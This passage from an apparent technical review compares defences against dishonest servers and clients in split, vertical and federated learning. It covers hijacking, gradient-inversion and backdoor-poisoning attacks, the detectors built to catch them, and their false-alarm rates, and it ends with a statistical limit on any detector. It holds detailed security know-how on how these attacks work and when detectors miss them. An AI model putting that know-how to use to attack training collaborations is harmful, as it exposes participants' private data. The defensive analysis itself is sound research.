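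The false alarm rate was zero on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, 2 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 14 per cent on CIFAR-100. SplitGuard's Voting policy had similar rates on the last two sets but needed more than 500 steps, so SplitOut's main advantage at this setting is its speed.

The 2023 version of the paper reported a false alarm rate of 2 per cent on CIFAR-100 with the same share and window. If the runs are independent, chance is unlikely to explain the difference between 2 false alarms in 100 runs and 14 in 100. The set-up may have changed, or the result may depend heavily on the particular rehearsal. If many test runs shared one set of stored gradients, a single unrepresentative rehearsal would affect all of them.

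SplitOut also caught every run of a backdoor attack, in which the server makes the trained model misbehave whenever an input contains a secret mark. Like the reconstruction attack, this attack starts by steering the client's layers towards a chosen form of embedding. Because SplitOut learns only from honest gradients, it needs no information about what the server plans to do afterwards. It still caught at least 98 per cent of attacks by servers designed to avoid detection.

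Erdoğan and colleagues found that even 0.1 per cent of the client's data might be enough to detect the plain hijack on EMNIST, a larger collection of handwritten digits.

### More rehearsal, or a longer window

A client can try to reduce false alarms by rehearsing on more data or by combining more verdicts. The number of verdicts matters a great deal on difficult images, such as those in CIFAR-10. When the client raised the alarm there after a single suspicious gradient, it accused the honest server in as many as 98 per cent of runs. A vote over ten gradients reduced the rate to 2 per cent when the client rehearsed on 1 per cent of the data.

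Experiments in an earlier version of the paper show that rehearsing on more data can partly replace voting. With single gradients, the false alarm rate on CIFAR-10 was 58 per cent when the client rehearsed on 1 per cent of its data, 7 per cent when it used 10 per cent, and 1 per cent when it used a quarter. On CIFAR-100, the rates for the same shares were 70, 23 and 10 per cent, and the rate reached about 2 per cent only when the client used half its data. MNIST hardly needed more data or voting, since its false alarm rate was 3 per cent at every share and the alarm in hijacked runs usually came at the first gradient.

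With a window of ten, more data did not always help. On CIFAR-100, the false alarm rate in the later experiments rose from 14 per cent at a 1 per cent share of the data to 41 per cent at a 10 per cent share, then fell to 14 per cent at a 25 per cent share and to zero at larger shares. The reason for the rise is unclear, since a longer rehearsal should normally make the detector more tolerant. The earlier experiments produced no false alarms at the 10 per cent share, which again suggests that the outcome depends on details of the rehearsal. A client with data as complex as CIFAR-100 can't assume that rehearsing with ten times as much data will give it a better detector.

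Greater tolerance also delays the alarm. In the earlier experiments with a window of ten, the average alarm on CIFAR-100 moved from about step 11 to about step 44 as the share of data used for rehearsal grew from 1 per cent to 100 per cent. On CIFAR-10 it moved from about step 10 to step 14, and with three quarters of the data or more the detector missed one hijack in 100. These delays are harmless because the hijack needs far longer to produce good images. The rehearsal is a bigger drawback, since a client that rehearses on all its data trains the entire network for a full pass before it has received any help from the server.

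### The one-class support vector machine

Other methods could replace the local outlier factor. A common one is the one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the honest examples and flags whatever falls outside it. The boundary depends on a setting called $\nu$ (nu), which is described in the scikit-learn documentation as the probability that a new but regular observation lands outside. In principle, a client could use $\nu$ to choose how often a single honest gradient is flagged, whereas the local outlier factor's cut-off of 1.5 does not correspond to any such rate.

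Eight stored gradients are far too few to place a boundary that only one honest gradient in 100 would cross. The method also needs a kernel, the function that measures similarity between examples, and usually a bandwidth, which determines how closely the boundary follows them. According to the library's guide, there is no exact formula for choosing the bandwidth. If it is too narrow, the boundary fits each stored gradient so tightly that new honest ones fall outside, and if it is too wide, hijacked gradients fall inside. A client with no examples of hijacked gradients has little to guide its choice.

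The local outlier factor avoids this decision because SplitOut always uses the largest possible $k$. That leaves the client to choose only the data share and the window, compared with six settings for SplitGuard. (The library's cut-off is a third setting, but the client can leave it alone.)

### Rehearsing with a different network

So far, the client has rehearsed with the same network the server uses. Erdoğan and colleagues also tested a client whose network differed from the server's, over 50 runs per setting. SplitOut still detected every hijack, but on the colour photographs it usually flagged honest servers as well. The table gives false alarm rates for a window of ten.

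| Share of data rehearsed | CIFAR-10, same network | CIFAR-10, different network | CIFAR-100, same network | CIFAR-100, different network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 100% | 14% | 100% |
| 10% | 3% | 98% | 41% | 100% |
| 25% | 0% | 76% | 14% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 16% | 0% | 50% |
| 75% | 0% | 4% | 0% | 6% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |

The perfect detection rate is meaningless in the rows where the false alarm rate is 100 per cent, because a detector that always raises the alarm catches every attack. A client that doesn't know the server's design and rehearses on 1 per cent of its photographs can't use an alarm to tell an attack from honest training.

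A long rehearsal mostly fixes the mismatch, probably because its gradients cover a wider range that includes the honest server's gradients. The client must use at least three quarters of its data to bring the rate down to a few per cent, so a long rehearsal suits only clients that could train the network themselves.

When the client voted over a window of ten gradients, the mismatch caused no false alarms on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST at any share. When it judged single gradients, it accused the honest server in 84 per cent of runs on MNIST and in 64 to 82 per cent on Fashion-MNIST. Most honest runs therefore had at least one gradient that looked wrong, but none had six within ten steps. A client that is unsure of the server's design should use the vote, even on simple images.

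According to its project page, SplitOut assumes that clients know the full design or a good approximation of it. The table suggests that on complex images, clients need either a very good approximation or a very long rehearsal.

### Attacks that begin in the second pass

Honest gradients drift during training, so the first steps of a rehearsal may not show what later gradients look like. Erdoğan and colleagues tested this with a server that trained honestly for the first pass through the data and began hijacking the training in the second.

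A client that had rehearsed only the first pass, on 1 per cent of its data, raised a false alarm in every honest run. By the second pass, honest gradients differed so much from those stored during the rehearsal that the client classified them all as attacks.

A client that rehearsed for two passes and stored the gradients from the second caught only 24 per cent of the attacks, even with all of its data and a window of ten. The stored gradients came from the right stage of training, but the detector accepted too wide a range of gradients. The large $k$ may be partly responsible, since a few stray gradients among several hundred are enough to widen the accepted range for all the others.

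A server that starts its hijack after an honest first pass can still learn to decode the client's pictures, because the client sends the same ones in every pass. In their 2026 survey, Liu and colleagues describe SplitOut as stopping hijacks at an early stage. This is accurate for an attack that begins with the training, but given the second-pass results, a client has little reason to rely on the detector after the first pass. Erdoğan and colleagues leave attacks that start after several honest passes as an open problem, which may need more rehearsal data or a different detector.

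A client might be able to use SplitOut for the first pass and SplitGuard from then on, because SplitGuard's test gets stronger as training continues and does not depend on an old rehearsal. However, SplitGuard's published error rates cover only the first pass.

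## Does the detection carry over to vertical learning?

SplitGuard, Gradients Scrutinizer and SplitOut all assume the client has labels, and SplitOut also assumes it can run the whole network. In vertical learning, the party whose data are at risk usually has neither the labels nor the rest of the network.

Suppose a finance company wants to predict which customers will default on a loan. It has their investment records, and a bank has spending records for the same people (*URVFL* uses this pairing as its example). The finance company is the active party, which holds the labels (who defaulted) and the model's upper layers, and the bank is the passive party. In each training batch, the bank sees only the 64 customers the finance company names, the 64 embeddings it sends for them, and the 64 gradients it gets back.

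The finance company can hijack the bank's layers just as a split-learning server can, but the bank has much less to check the gradients against. *CausShield* (2026) proposes a defence for passive parties and assumes that they have no labels, no auxiliary data and no contact with one another.

### What each detector needs

SplitGuard needs control over the labels, which a split-learning client has and the bank does not.

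The bank chooses which record it sends under each customer's name, so it could swap two customers' embeddings. The finance company would then pair each embedding with the other customer's label, and if the company is honest, its gradients should change. This would be a weaker test than SplitGuard's. If 23 per cent of customers default, two customers picked at random have different labels only about 35 per cent of the time, so most swaps would pair each embedding with a label of the same value as before. The swap would also pair each embedding with the wrong investment records, so the gradients from a hijacker that uses those records might change too.

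Gradients Scrutinizer needs the labels because it sorts pairs of gradients by whether their labels match. The bank could try to recover the labels by clustering the gradients, as Liu and Lyu did. *Label Privacy in Split Learning for Large Models with Parameter-Efficient Training* (2024) shows that this can also work when a large language model is trained honestly to classify the sentiment of sentences.

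However, labels recovered this way are useless for detection because clustering groups similar gradients together regardless of who sent them. In the earlier example with four gradients, clustering would always choose the division with the largest gap, so a hijacker would go undetected.

SplitOut compares gradients without using labels, but Erdoğan and colleagues use labelled examples for the rehearsal. To rehearse the same way, the bank would need the labels, the finance company's records for the same customers and the design of the finance company's layers. It could instead rehearse a substitute task, such as predicting one of its own columns with an invented upper network. That seems unlikely to work, since rehearsing with the wrong network on 1 per cent of the colour photographs led to a false alarm in every honest run. In the bank's rehearsal, the task and half of the features would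 be wrong as well.

### What could fill the gap, and what it costs

The finance company could disclose the labels, but for Gradients Scrutinizer to reach a decision at step 59, as it did in split learning, the bank would need to know whether each of up to 3,776 customers had defaulted. The finance company could try to reveal less by disclosing only which customers in a batch share a label. With two classes, the bank would then learn everything except which group had defaulted, and if far fewer than half of customers default, it could easily tell that the smaller group had.

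An honest finance company also has a reason to disguise its gradients, because they leak its labels. If it adds noise to hide the labels, it weakens the pattern that Gradients Scrutinizer detects, and its gradients look more like a hijacker's. The bank would also be relying on labels from the party it is checking.

A joint rehearsal would let the finance company keep its labels to itself. The two parties would train together briefly, and the bank would store the gradients for SplitOut. But the bank must be sure the rehearsal is honest, since a hijacked one would teach the detector to accept hijacks. The finance company therefore can't simply run its part on its own machines. The parties could rehearse on invented or public records to protect real customers, but the gradients would be less like those from the real training. To get a 1 per cent false alarm rate from the conformal rule, they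 would have to rehearse 99 times.

A third party could hold the labels instead. Yu and colleagues describe a coordinator that passes messages between the parties and manages their encryption keys. An independent coordinator could also collect the labels and gradients, run Gradients Scrutinizer and tell the bank only the verdict. In many systems, however, the active party acts as coordinator, and that arrangement would not help the bank.

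Even an independent coordinator is a privacy risk. In *On the Inference (In-)Security of Vertical Federated Learning*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) assume that the coordinator does its work correctly but may try to infer private data from what it receives. They also have to assume that it doesn't collude with either party.

### Reconstruction with and without detection

*URVFL* reports tests of SplitGuard and Gradients Scrutinizer on five data sets, with half of the features on each side. Only the active party has labels in its protocol, so the tests are evidence of how the scores behave once someone has provided access to the labels. They don't show that a bank could compute the scores alone.

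The researchers kept SplitGuard's threshold at 0.9 and applied it to the average of the last ten scores. They also averaged Gradients Scrutinizer's scores, which were unstable, and set its threshold at 0.8. In both cases, the passive party stopped updating its layers when the average fell below the threshold.

The table gives the mean squared error of the attacker's reconstructions, so higher numbers mean better protection. "Hijack" is the feature-space hijacking attack. AGN, an older attack designed for vertical learning, trains a generator to imitate the private records using the embeddings and the attacker's own features. The attacker also had complete, labelled records for other people or images, one-tenth as many as in the training set.

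| Data set | Hijack, no detection | Hijack, SplitGuard | Hijack, Gradients Scrutinizer | AGN, no detection | AGN, SplitGuard | AGN, Gradients Scrutinizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 0.50 | 0.79 | did not work | 0.97 | 1.42 | did not work |
| RT_IOT2022 | 1.58 | 1.69 | 1.74 | 2.23 | 2.40 | 2.57 |
| MNIST | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
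| Tiny ImageNet | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 1.24 | 1.96 |

Credit and RT_IOT2022 are tables of records, and the researchers scaled every column to have a variance of 1. An attacker who guessed the average of each column would therefore have an error of about 1. Relative to that baseline, the hijack recovered about half of the variation in the private Credit columns without a detection method, and about a fifth with SplitGuard. Part of what the attacker still recovered with SplitGuard may come from its own half of the records, which it can use to partly predict the other half whatever the bank does.

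On RT_IOT2022, a dataset of network traffic from connected devices, even the undetected hijack did worse than guessing averages, so detection had little to prevent.

Detection made the most difference on images. SplitGuard raised the hijack's error almost tenfold on MNIST, although the results varied a lot between the five repeats. On CIFAR-10, the structural similarity between originals and reconstructions fell from 0.53 to 0.13 with SplitGuard and to 0.31 with Gradients Scrutinizer. SplitGuard limited the hijack to a similarity of 0.09 in the split-learning tests by Fu and colleagues, but those tests used different networks, and the attacker in the vertical tests already had half of every image.

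These errors don't show how often either detector would accuse an honest finance company. In split learning, the same ten-score rule for SplitGuard often accused honest servers on colour photographs, and nothing about vertical learning suggests it would do so less often there.

*URVFL* also presents an attack that neither detector caught.

### Why Gradients Scrutinizer failed on Credit

The threshold that Fu and colleagues used on several image sets did not carry over to vertical learning, and its replacement, 0.8, is stricter. In the earlier worked example of an honest run, it would raise the gap needed to pass from about 0.48 to about 0.66, with the other settings unchanged.

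*URVFL* reports no results for Gradients Scrutinizer on Credit, the data set closest to the bank's situation, because the method did not work there. The paper attributes this to the small number of features (23) and the uneven labels, which split 77 to 23 per cent.

Uneven labels can distort the gap. In a batch of 64 customers with 15 in the smaller class, only 105 of the 1,281 same-label pairs come from that class, so the same-label average almost entirely reflects the larger class.

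This undermines the earlier argument that the expected gap is positive whenever the class averages differ, because that argument needed equally common classes. Suppose that, after scaling every gradient to length 1, the average is (0.2, 0) for the larger class and (0.6, 0) for the smaller one. With equal classes, the expected gap is half the squared distance between the averages, or 0.08. With a 77–23 split it is

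$$\frac{0.77^2\times0.2^2+0.23^2\times0.6^2}{0.77^2+0.23^2}-0.2\times0.6\approx-0.05.$$

An honest server would then look worse than a hijacker with no gap. But unevenness may not be the whole explanation. With only two classes, their honest gradients point in opposite directions at the network's output. If the finance company's layers preserve this difference, the gap should be large.

### An attacker that follows the procedure

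On Credit, hijacking had little advantage over a passive attack. SDAR, the passive attack described earlier, had an error of 0.53, compared with 0.50 for the undetected hijack and 0.79 for the hijack under SplitGuard. An attacker facing SplitGuard would have done better with SDAR, which no gradient detector could have caught because it computes every gradient honestly. On CIFAR-10, the hijack kept a clear advantage over SDAR, whose error was 0.31.

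For tables of customer records, this strengthens the case for protecting the data directly. *CausShield* does this by changing the embeddings to expose less private information before the passive party sends them, but it is designed only for passive attacks.

*PRIVEE* (Madabushi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) protects passive parties after training, when an active party might reconstruct their features from the model's prediction scores. A trusted coordinator alters the scores but keeps their order, so the predicted class stays the same. The protection weakens if the attacker can repeat the same query without limit.

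Neither defence tries to identify a dishonest party. For clients, the 2026 survey by Liu and colleagues describes only the three familiar detectors, all of which use labels at some stage. Detectors from 2025 for federated clients, such as *Hear No Evil* and *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, inspect the complete model that the server sends out, which a bank in vertical learning never receives.

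### Checking a random sample in protected hardware

Huang and colleagues' VeFIA needs no threshold from honest runs. It protects the active party from a dishonest passive party when they make predictions after training. In their example, a bank asks a payment company to help decide whether a card transaction is fraudulent. The bank holds the labels, and the payment company could send false embeddings. In their tests, such tampering reduced prediction accuracy by an average of 34 percentage points.

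VeFIA relies on a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a computer whose owner cannot read or alter what runs there. The payment company has one on its own premises. The audit works as follows:

1. Before the parties match their records, the protected hardware computes a hash of the payment company's data, a short fingerprint that changes if the data change.
2. After training, the bank checks that the model is accurate enough, and the hardware stores a hash of the payment company's layers.
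3. When the bank requests predictions, the payment company computes all the embeddings on its ordinary machines. The bank secretly sends the hardware a random selection of the same requests.
4. The hardware confirms that the data and layers still match their hashes. It computes the first layers for the selected requests, and a coordinator computes the rest.
5. The bank compares the two sets of results. A mismatch means that the payment company has tampered with its computation.

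The same data and layers should give the same embedding, so the bank has a correct embedding to compare with. SplitGuard and the other gradient detectors have no correct gradient to compare with, so they must judge whether a gradient looks normal. A system that compares embeddings might need a small tolerance for rounding differences between machines, but it would not need to learn a range of honest behaviour. In the tests, VeFIA raised no false alarms on the sampled predictions. Three statistical detectors caught only 29 per cent of tampered predictions on average.

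The remaining uncertainty comes from sampling. If the payment company tampers with $t$ of $N$ predictions and the bank checks $s$ of them, the chance that the sample contains at least one tampered prediction is

$$1-\binom{N-t}{s}\bigg/\binom{N}{s}.$$

If two of ten predictions are false, a sample of three has a 53 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Detection quickly becomes almost certain as the sample grows. The protected hardware is slow, so Huang and colleagues check only as many predictions as it can finish while the ordinary machines process the full set.

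| Data set | Predictions | Share checked | Tampering needed for 99.99% detection, by the formula | Same, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 21,969 | 34.4% | 0.11% | 0.10% |
| Card fraud | 170,589 | 39.6% | 0.011% | 0.010% |
| Medical images | 17,687 | 0.42% | 11.7% | 10.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 15,000 | 0.35% | 16.2% | 11.2% |

Huang and colleagues summarise this as 99.99 per cent detection once tampering exceeds 5.4 per cent, but the 5.4 per cent is an average of four very different measured values. The formula gives an average of about 7 per cent. A payment company that falsified a single CIFAR-10 prediction would have a 0.35 per cent chance of being caught.

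The audit also reduces privacy, because the coordinator receives the output of the payment company's first layers. Huang and colleagues train the network to add noise at that point, which lowers accuracy by about half a percentage point. Their guarantee doesn't cover side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as timing or power use.

VeFIA assumes honest training, so it would not protect the bank in the original example. A version that protected the bank would need protected hardware at the finance company that held the labels and could recompute gradients from the current state of the upper layers. Sampling would work well here because a hijacker has to send false gradients for hundreds of steps. If the hardware checked a random 5 per cent of steps, it would have about a 99.4 per cent chance of catching a hijack within 100 steps, long before the attack usually produces good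 pictures.

Cryptography might replace the hardware. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes proofs that a model's owner trained it by the declared procedure on a fixed data set, without revealing the data or the model. In that design one party supplies both the features and the labels, so for vertical learning the proof would also have to cover the embeddings the bank sends at each step. The proof would show that the finance company had used the labels it committed to, but not that those labels were correct.

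## How is honest behaviour used as a yardstick in federated learning and against dishonest clients?

A federated client can check its server more thoroughly than the bank can, because it receives the complete model, but it has less time to do so. A split-learning hijack takes hundreds of steps, whereas a dishonest federated server can follow the procedure for most of training and send a manipulated model in just one round. The client's reply to that model may reveal individual records, so the client has to inspect every model before replying.

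These attacks exploit the fully connected layers of a network, where each neuron multiplies the inputs by its weights and adds a constant, the bias. If only one record in a batch activates a neuron, dividing the gradient for the neuron's weights by the gradient for its bias gives that record's input to the layer. Normally many records activate each neuron and their contributions mix, so the attacker changes the model to separate them.

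*On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, which Carletti, Foggia and colleagues released in November 2025, tests whether clients can detect four recent attacks of this kind. The server sets the weights by a fixed procedure in two of the attacks and trains the manipulated model on data resembling the clients' in the other two.

### Weights that training would not produce

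Against the fixed recipes, the client examines each fully connected layer in four ways. It raises the alarm if any one result is abnormal:

- **Neuron diversity** is the average distance between the neurons' lists of weights. The standard limit is 0.001, and anything lower is suspicious.
- **Weight entropy** measures how varied the weights are. The client sorts them into bins and computes $-\sum p_i \log_2 p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share in bin $i$. The limit is 3, the value for weights spread evenly over eight bins.
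- **Rank ratio** is the rank of the weight matrix (the number of neurons whose weights are not combinations of the others') divided by the highest rank possible. The limit is 0.8.
- **Bias regularity** is a yes-or-no test of whether the biases are in increasing order or evenly spaced.

One of the attacks gives every neuron in a layer the same weights. The diversity is then zero, and in a layer with 100 neurons and at least as many inputs, the rank ratio is 0.01. Honest training is very unlikely to produce these values. Ten unrelated biases would also be in increasing order by chance only about once in 3.6 million times.

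However, the bias test needs an exception for small layers. A network that sorts scans into healthy and diseased may have only two biases in its last layer. The single gap between them always counts as regular, so a client that applied the test as written would reject every model. The experiments used image sets with at least ten classes, where this problem does not arise.

### Comparing losses with the last trusted model

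A trained manipulation leaves no such pattern in the weights, but it tends to make the model worse at its official task. In the experiments, a victim's accuracy on its own 64 records fell sharply in the round when it received the manipulated model. The client therefore keeps the model it trained in its most recent round and computes the loss on each of its records with both that model and the new one.

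Suppose that a client has ten records, with losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 1.0 under the trusted model. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation 0.245. One check counts a record as an outlier if its new loss is more than three old standard deviations above the old mean:

$$0.4 + 3 \times 0.245 \approx 1.13$$

Under the new model, the first seven losses stay the same and the last three rise to 1.5, 2.0 and 12.0. Three records in ten are now outliers, and the standard limit is 10 per cent, so the model fails this check. It also fails the other three:

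| Check | Trusted model | New model | The model fails if the new value is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest loss | 1.0 | 12.0 | above 10 and over 10 times the old one |
| Share of outliers | 0% | 30% | above 10% |
| 95th percentile of the losses | 0.82 | 7.5 | over 3 times the old one |
| Standard deviation divided by mean | 0.61 | 2.0 | over 1.5 times the old one |

The client raises the alarm when a model fails at least two checks. If the new model had only raised the largest loss from 1.0 to 1.3, it would have passed all four.

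The client also compares the lengths of the gradients for single records, because one of the trained attacks makes them unusually short. It checks whether the average length has fallen by more than half, whether the standard deviation has fallen by more than a fifth, and whether the average is below a tenth of its old value. As before, it raises the alarm if at least two of these are true. The third condition is enough by itself, because the first is always true when it is.

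### Detection and false alarms, round by round

Carletti and colleagues offer three presets for these limits (conservative, standard and aggressive) instead of calibrating them on a quantile of honest scores. The aggressive preset is so strict that a model can fail the check on 95th-percentile loss even if that loss has fallen slightly.

With the standard preset, the checks caught every attack in ten runs of each of 22 combinations of attack, image set and number of clients. False alarm rates, measured per honest round rather than per run, were mostly below 1 per cent. The exceptions were all in groups of ten clients, where the rate reached 34 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 24 per cent on Fashion-MNIST. The conservative preset reduced both rates to about 4 per cent and still caught nearly all the attacks.

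At 4 per cent, a client would still raise about eight false alarms in 200 rounds. But it can respond to an alarm by sitting out the round, and it loses far less that way than by leaving the collaboration.

Most of the false alarms came from the loss checks, possibly because the trusted model has just been trained on the client's own records and fits them closely. If its losses on those records average 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.01, every loss above 0.05 counts as an outlier. An honest new model averaged from ten clients could have losses above 0.05 on most of the records and fail the 95th-percentile check too.

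The checks also worked in the second round of training, the earliest attack in the main tests. In the first round the client has no trusted model, so it compares the server's model with a randomly initialised network or a public pre-trained one. The researchers tested this comparison in runs where only 30 per cent of clients took part in each round, so that some victims were attacked the first time they were chosen. Averaged over 30 threshold settings, the area under the detection curve was at least 0.989. (A score that separated attacked and honest rounds perfectly would reach 1, and a random one 0.5.)

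Clients that join late could be harder to protect. The gradient checks flag unusually short gradients, but a well-trained honest model normally produces much shorter gradients than a random network. At 30 per cent participation, a client waits only 3.3 rounds on average for its first turn, so probably few clients in these tests joined late.

On a data-centre graphics processor, the weight tests for ResNet-18 took 0.2 seconds, the loss checks 1.4 seconds and the gradient checks 10.5 seconds, but they would take much longer on a phone.

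### Comparing a model with its own first steps

*Hear No Evil*, which Wang and Li released in June 2025, does not need an earlier model. Before regular training begins, the client runs five trial steps on 128 of its records. After each step it notes the mean, standard deviation and largest absolute value of the weights and biases in the layers that attackers usually alter. It does the same for the outputs of up to three batch-normalisation layers, which rescale values across a batch. It then expresses each new value $x$ as a Z-score, using the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the values from earlier steps:

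$$Z = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}$$

If the average weight in a layer has been 0.0100, 0.0101, 0.0100 and 0.0101, then the mean $\mu$ is 0.01005 and the standard deviation $\sigma$ is 0.00005. A new value of 0.0111 has a Z-score of 21. The client rejects the model if any Z-score exceeds a preset threshold.

The usual Z-score cutoff of 3, which a normally distributed quantity exceeds in either direction about once in 370 times, is useless here because a few nearly identical values make $\sigma$ tiny. In an honestly trained ResNet-18, the largest Z-scores rose as the network learned, then fluctuated, with peaks just under 4,000. A client that set its threshold from the first few rounds would probably have rejected honest models later.

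Under one of the older attacks, the Z-scores for the biases reached almost 100 billion, so the two models were easy to tell apart. *Hear No Evil* gives no threshold value or error rates, and it plots honest Z-scores for only one network. A client would have to calibrate the threshold on its own honest rounds.

Wang and Li see the detector as an extra precaution. They argue that trained manipulations rarely survive in practice because clients usually train for many steps before replying, which overwrites the server's changes. They also note that the best-known attack of this type depends on batch normalisation, which many modern networks no longer use.

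### A server that suspects its clients

Clients can be dishonest too and plant backdoors, which let them use a hidden mark, or trigger, to get the answer they want from the finished model. The server cannot inspect the clients' data, so it has to judge them by their effect on training.

In federated learning, the server can compare the clients' updates because they all start from the same model. Split-learning clients that take turns each start from a different point, so even two honest clients with identical data would produce different results. In *HealSplit*, Xie and Lyu report that defences borrowed from federated learning work less well in a hybrid of the two methods because the server does not see complete model updates.

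Rieger, Pegoraro and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSplit*, present what they believe is the first defence against such clients in U-shaped split learning. The server works only with its own middle layers:

1. After each client's turn, the server saves a copy of these layers. It keeps the latest $N$ copies, one for each of the $N$ clients.
2. It calculates how the weights changed during each turn and breaks the change down into slow and fast waves with a discrete cosine transform, a method also used to compress images. It keeps only the slow waves.
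3. It measures the distance between each client's slow waves and everyone else's. The client's first score is the sum of the $N/2+1$ smallest distances.
4. It computes a second score from the angles between the saved copies, which shows how abruptly the weights changed direction.
5. The next client starts from the most recent copy that is among the $N/2+1$ lowest on both scores.

The first score relies on earlier findings that networks change mostly in their low-frequency components when they learn something new. A backdoor contradicts what the network has already learned, so planting one should cause a large change in those components. The server compares each client's turn with the other clients' latest turns, without a prior honest training run or a fixed threshold. It skips a suspicious client's work but lets the client take part again in the next round.

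With two dishonest clients out of ten, SafeSplit reduced the backdoor's success rate from 59 per cent to zero for one trigger on CIFAR-10, and from 93 to 0.1 per cent on CIFAR-100. The highest success rate with SafeSplit was 3.4 per cent, on Fashion-MNIST. Some of these successes may be ordinary mistakes, since Rieger and colleagues found in one test that a clean network gave the attacker's answer for 10.5 per cent of images with a trigger. The defence also worked when four of the ten clients were dishonest.

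Rieger and colleagues don't report a false alarm rate, but the ranking rule implies a high one. With ten clients, four of the ten copies always fail each score, even if every client is honest. If honest clients are equally likely to get any rank, the latest copy fails at least one of the two scores 40 to 80 per cent of the time, depending on how much the two rankings agree. The paper describes exclusions of honest clients as occasional, which is hard to reconcile with the rule as printed.

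Excluding a client does little harm, because the server loses only that client's turn. In a test without an attack, SafeSplit lowered accuracy after 50 rounds from 69.3 to 66.6 per cent. The gap between honest and dishonest scores shrinks near the end of training, so the researchers recommend stopping once accuracy levels off.

### Comparing examples instead of clients

In *SecureSplit*, Dou, Cui and colleagues (2026) compare training examples instead of ranking clients. Their main setting is vertical learning, which they call split learning. The server joins the clients' embeddings for each example, compresses the result to two numbers and expands it again with a formula that exaggerates small differences. It then finds the median of all the examples and the radius $R$ around it that contains half of them.

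Dropping everything outside $R$ would discard half the data, so the server enlarges the radius:

$$R_{\text{new}} = \left(1+\frac{1}{1.5+\sigma}\right)R$$

Here $\sigma$ is the variance of the transformed embeddings. The radius grows by half if $\sigma$ is 0.5, but by only a tenth if $\sigma$ is 8.5. The server is stricter when the examples are widely spread because poisoned examples tend to increase the spread.

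In the main tests, one of four clients was dishonest and poisoned 1 per cent of the examples. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 43 to 94 per cent of the time. SecureSplit reduced this to 2 to 9 per cent, and accuracy on clean images stayed about the same or improved. With three dishonest clients out of eight, the success rate was at most 14 per cent. SecureSplit also kept the rate below 10 per cent when one of only two clients was dishonest, because it needs a majority of honest examples rather than honest clients.

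Dou and colleagues report how well the attacks worked, but not how many honest examples the server threw away. Their CIFAR-10 results give some idea of the trade-off. The version that kept only the nearest half let through 1 to 4 per cent of attacks, compared with 4 to 8 per cent for the enlarged radius, but its accuracy was lower, at 79 to 82 per cent compared with 83 to 87 per cent.

The SecureSplit team also adapted its method to U-shaped split learning and retested SafeSplit there, using SafeSplit's original set-up of ten clients, two of them dishonest. The backdoor succeeded 15 to 32 per cent of the time under SafeSplit and 4 to 8 per cent under SecureSplit. In SafeSplit's own tests, success rates were below 5 per cent. The reason for the difference is unclear, and each team found its own method better, so a neutral comparison would be useful.

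### Past runs, the last trusted model, or the majority

| Yardstick | What it assumes | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Past honest runs | The rehearsal used a similar network and data and covered the same stage of training | The real training differs from the rehearsal |
| The last trusted model | That model was honest and is still recent | The party has no earlier model, or only a very old one |
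| The majority of peers | Most peers are honest and resemble one another | There are too few peers, or honest ones are unusual |

A split-learning client with only one server can't compare it with others, and it can't keep a trusted copy of the server's layers because it never receives them. It could compare new gradients with older ones from the same server, but if the server cheats from the first step, none of the older gradients are honest. The remaining option is to simulate honest training beforehand and learn a threshold from those runs, although this takes extra work.

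Federated clients that can contact each other can also compare hashes of the models they receive, which requires no threshold. In the experiments by Carletti and colleagues, the server sent the manipulated model only to its victims and the real one to everyone else, so comparing hashes would reveal the difference at once. This check would fail if the server sent everyone the same manipulated model.

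The reliability of a trusted model depends on the client's last decision. If the client misses an attack, it trains the manipulated model and uses the result as its reference for the next round. If it raises a false alarm, it sits out the round and keeps its old reference while the honest model moves further away, which could make another false alarm more likely.

Comparing clients with each other also requires enough of them. With two clients, SafeSplit's majority of $N/2+1$ includes both, so it never rejects either. In a larger group, the comparison can still reject an honest client whose data differ from the rest. For example, a children's hospital that trains with nine general hospitals may change the model in a different direction from the others every round, and the server could repeatedly skip its work. Rieger and colleagues tested uneven data, but each client still drew at least 60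 per cent of its records from the full range of classes.

SecureSplit could do the same to unusual patients. If a disease affects 1 per cent of them, its examples are as rare as the poisoned ones in the main tests, and they may also lie far from the median. The server could drop them all, and the model would never learn to recognise the disease. Overall accuracy would hardly reveal the problem, because misclassifying all of these patients would lower it by at most one percentage point.

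## When does a threshold learned from honest runs stop working?

Every detector described so far relies on a difference between what a party receives in honest training and what it receives during an attack. If that difference is small, no score or threshold can reliably tell the two apart. A standard result in statistics gives the exact limit on how well any detector can do.

### The most that any detector can catch

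Let $P_0$ be the probability distribution of everything a client observes in an honest run, and $P_1$ the distribution in an attacked run. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event $A$:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P_0,P_1)=\max_A\,\lvert P_1(A)-P_0(A)\rvert$$

The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all.

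Now let $A$ be the event that the alarm goes off. The detection rate is then $P_1(A)$ and the false alarm rate is $P_0(A)$, so

$$\text{detection rate}-\text{false alarm rate}=P_1(A)-P_0(A)\le\mathrm{TV}(P_0,P_1).$$

The proof holds for any score and threshold, however much computing power the client has. If the distance is 0.1 and the client accepts a false alarm rate of 2 per cent, it can catch at most 12 per cent of attacks. *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* (2022) traces the inequality to work on hypothesis testing from 2015.

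A detector can reach this limit. Suppose a score is low in 2 per cent of honest runs, medium in 18 per cent and high in 80 per cent, while the shares in attacked runs are 12, 18 and 70 per cent. The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, or 0.1. A client that raises the alarm only on low scores has a false alarm rate of 2 per cent and catches 12 per cent of attacks.

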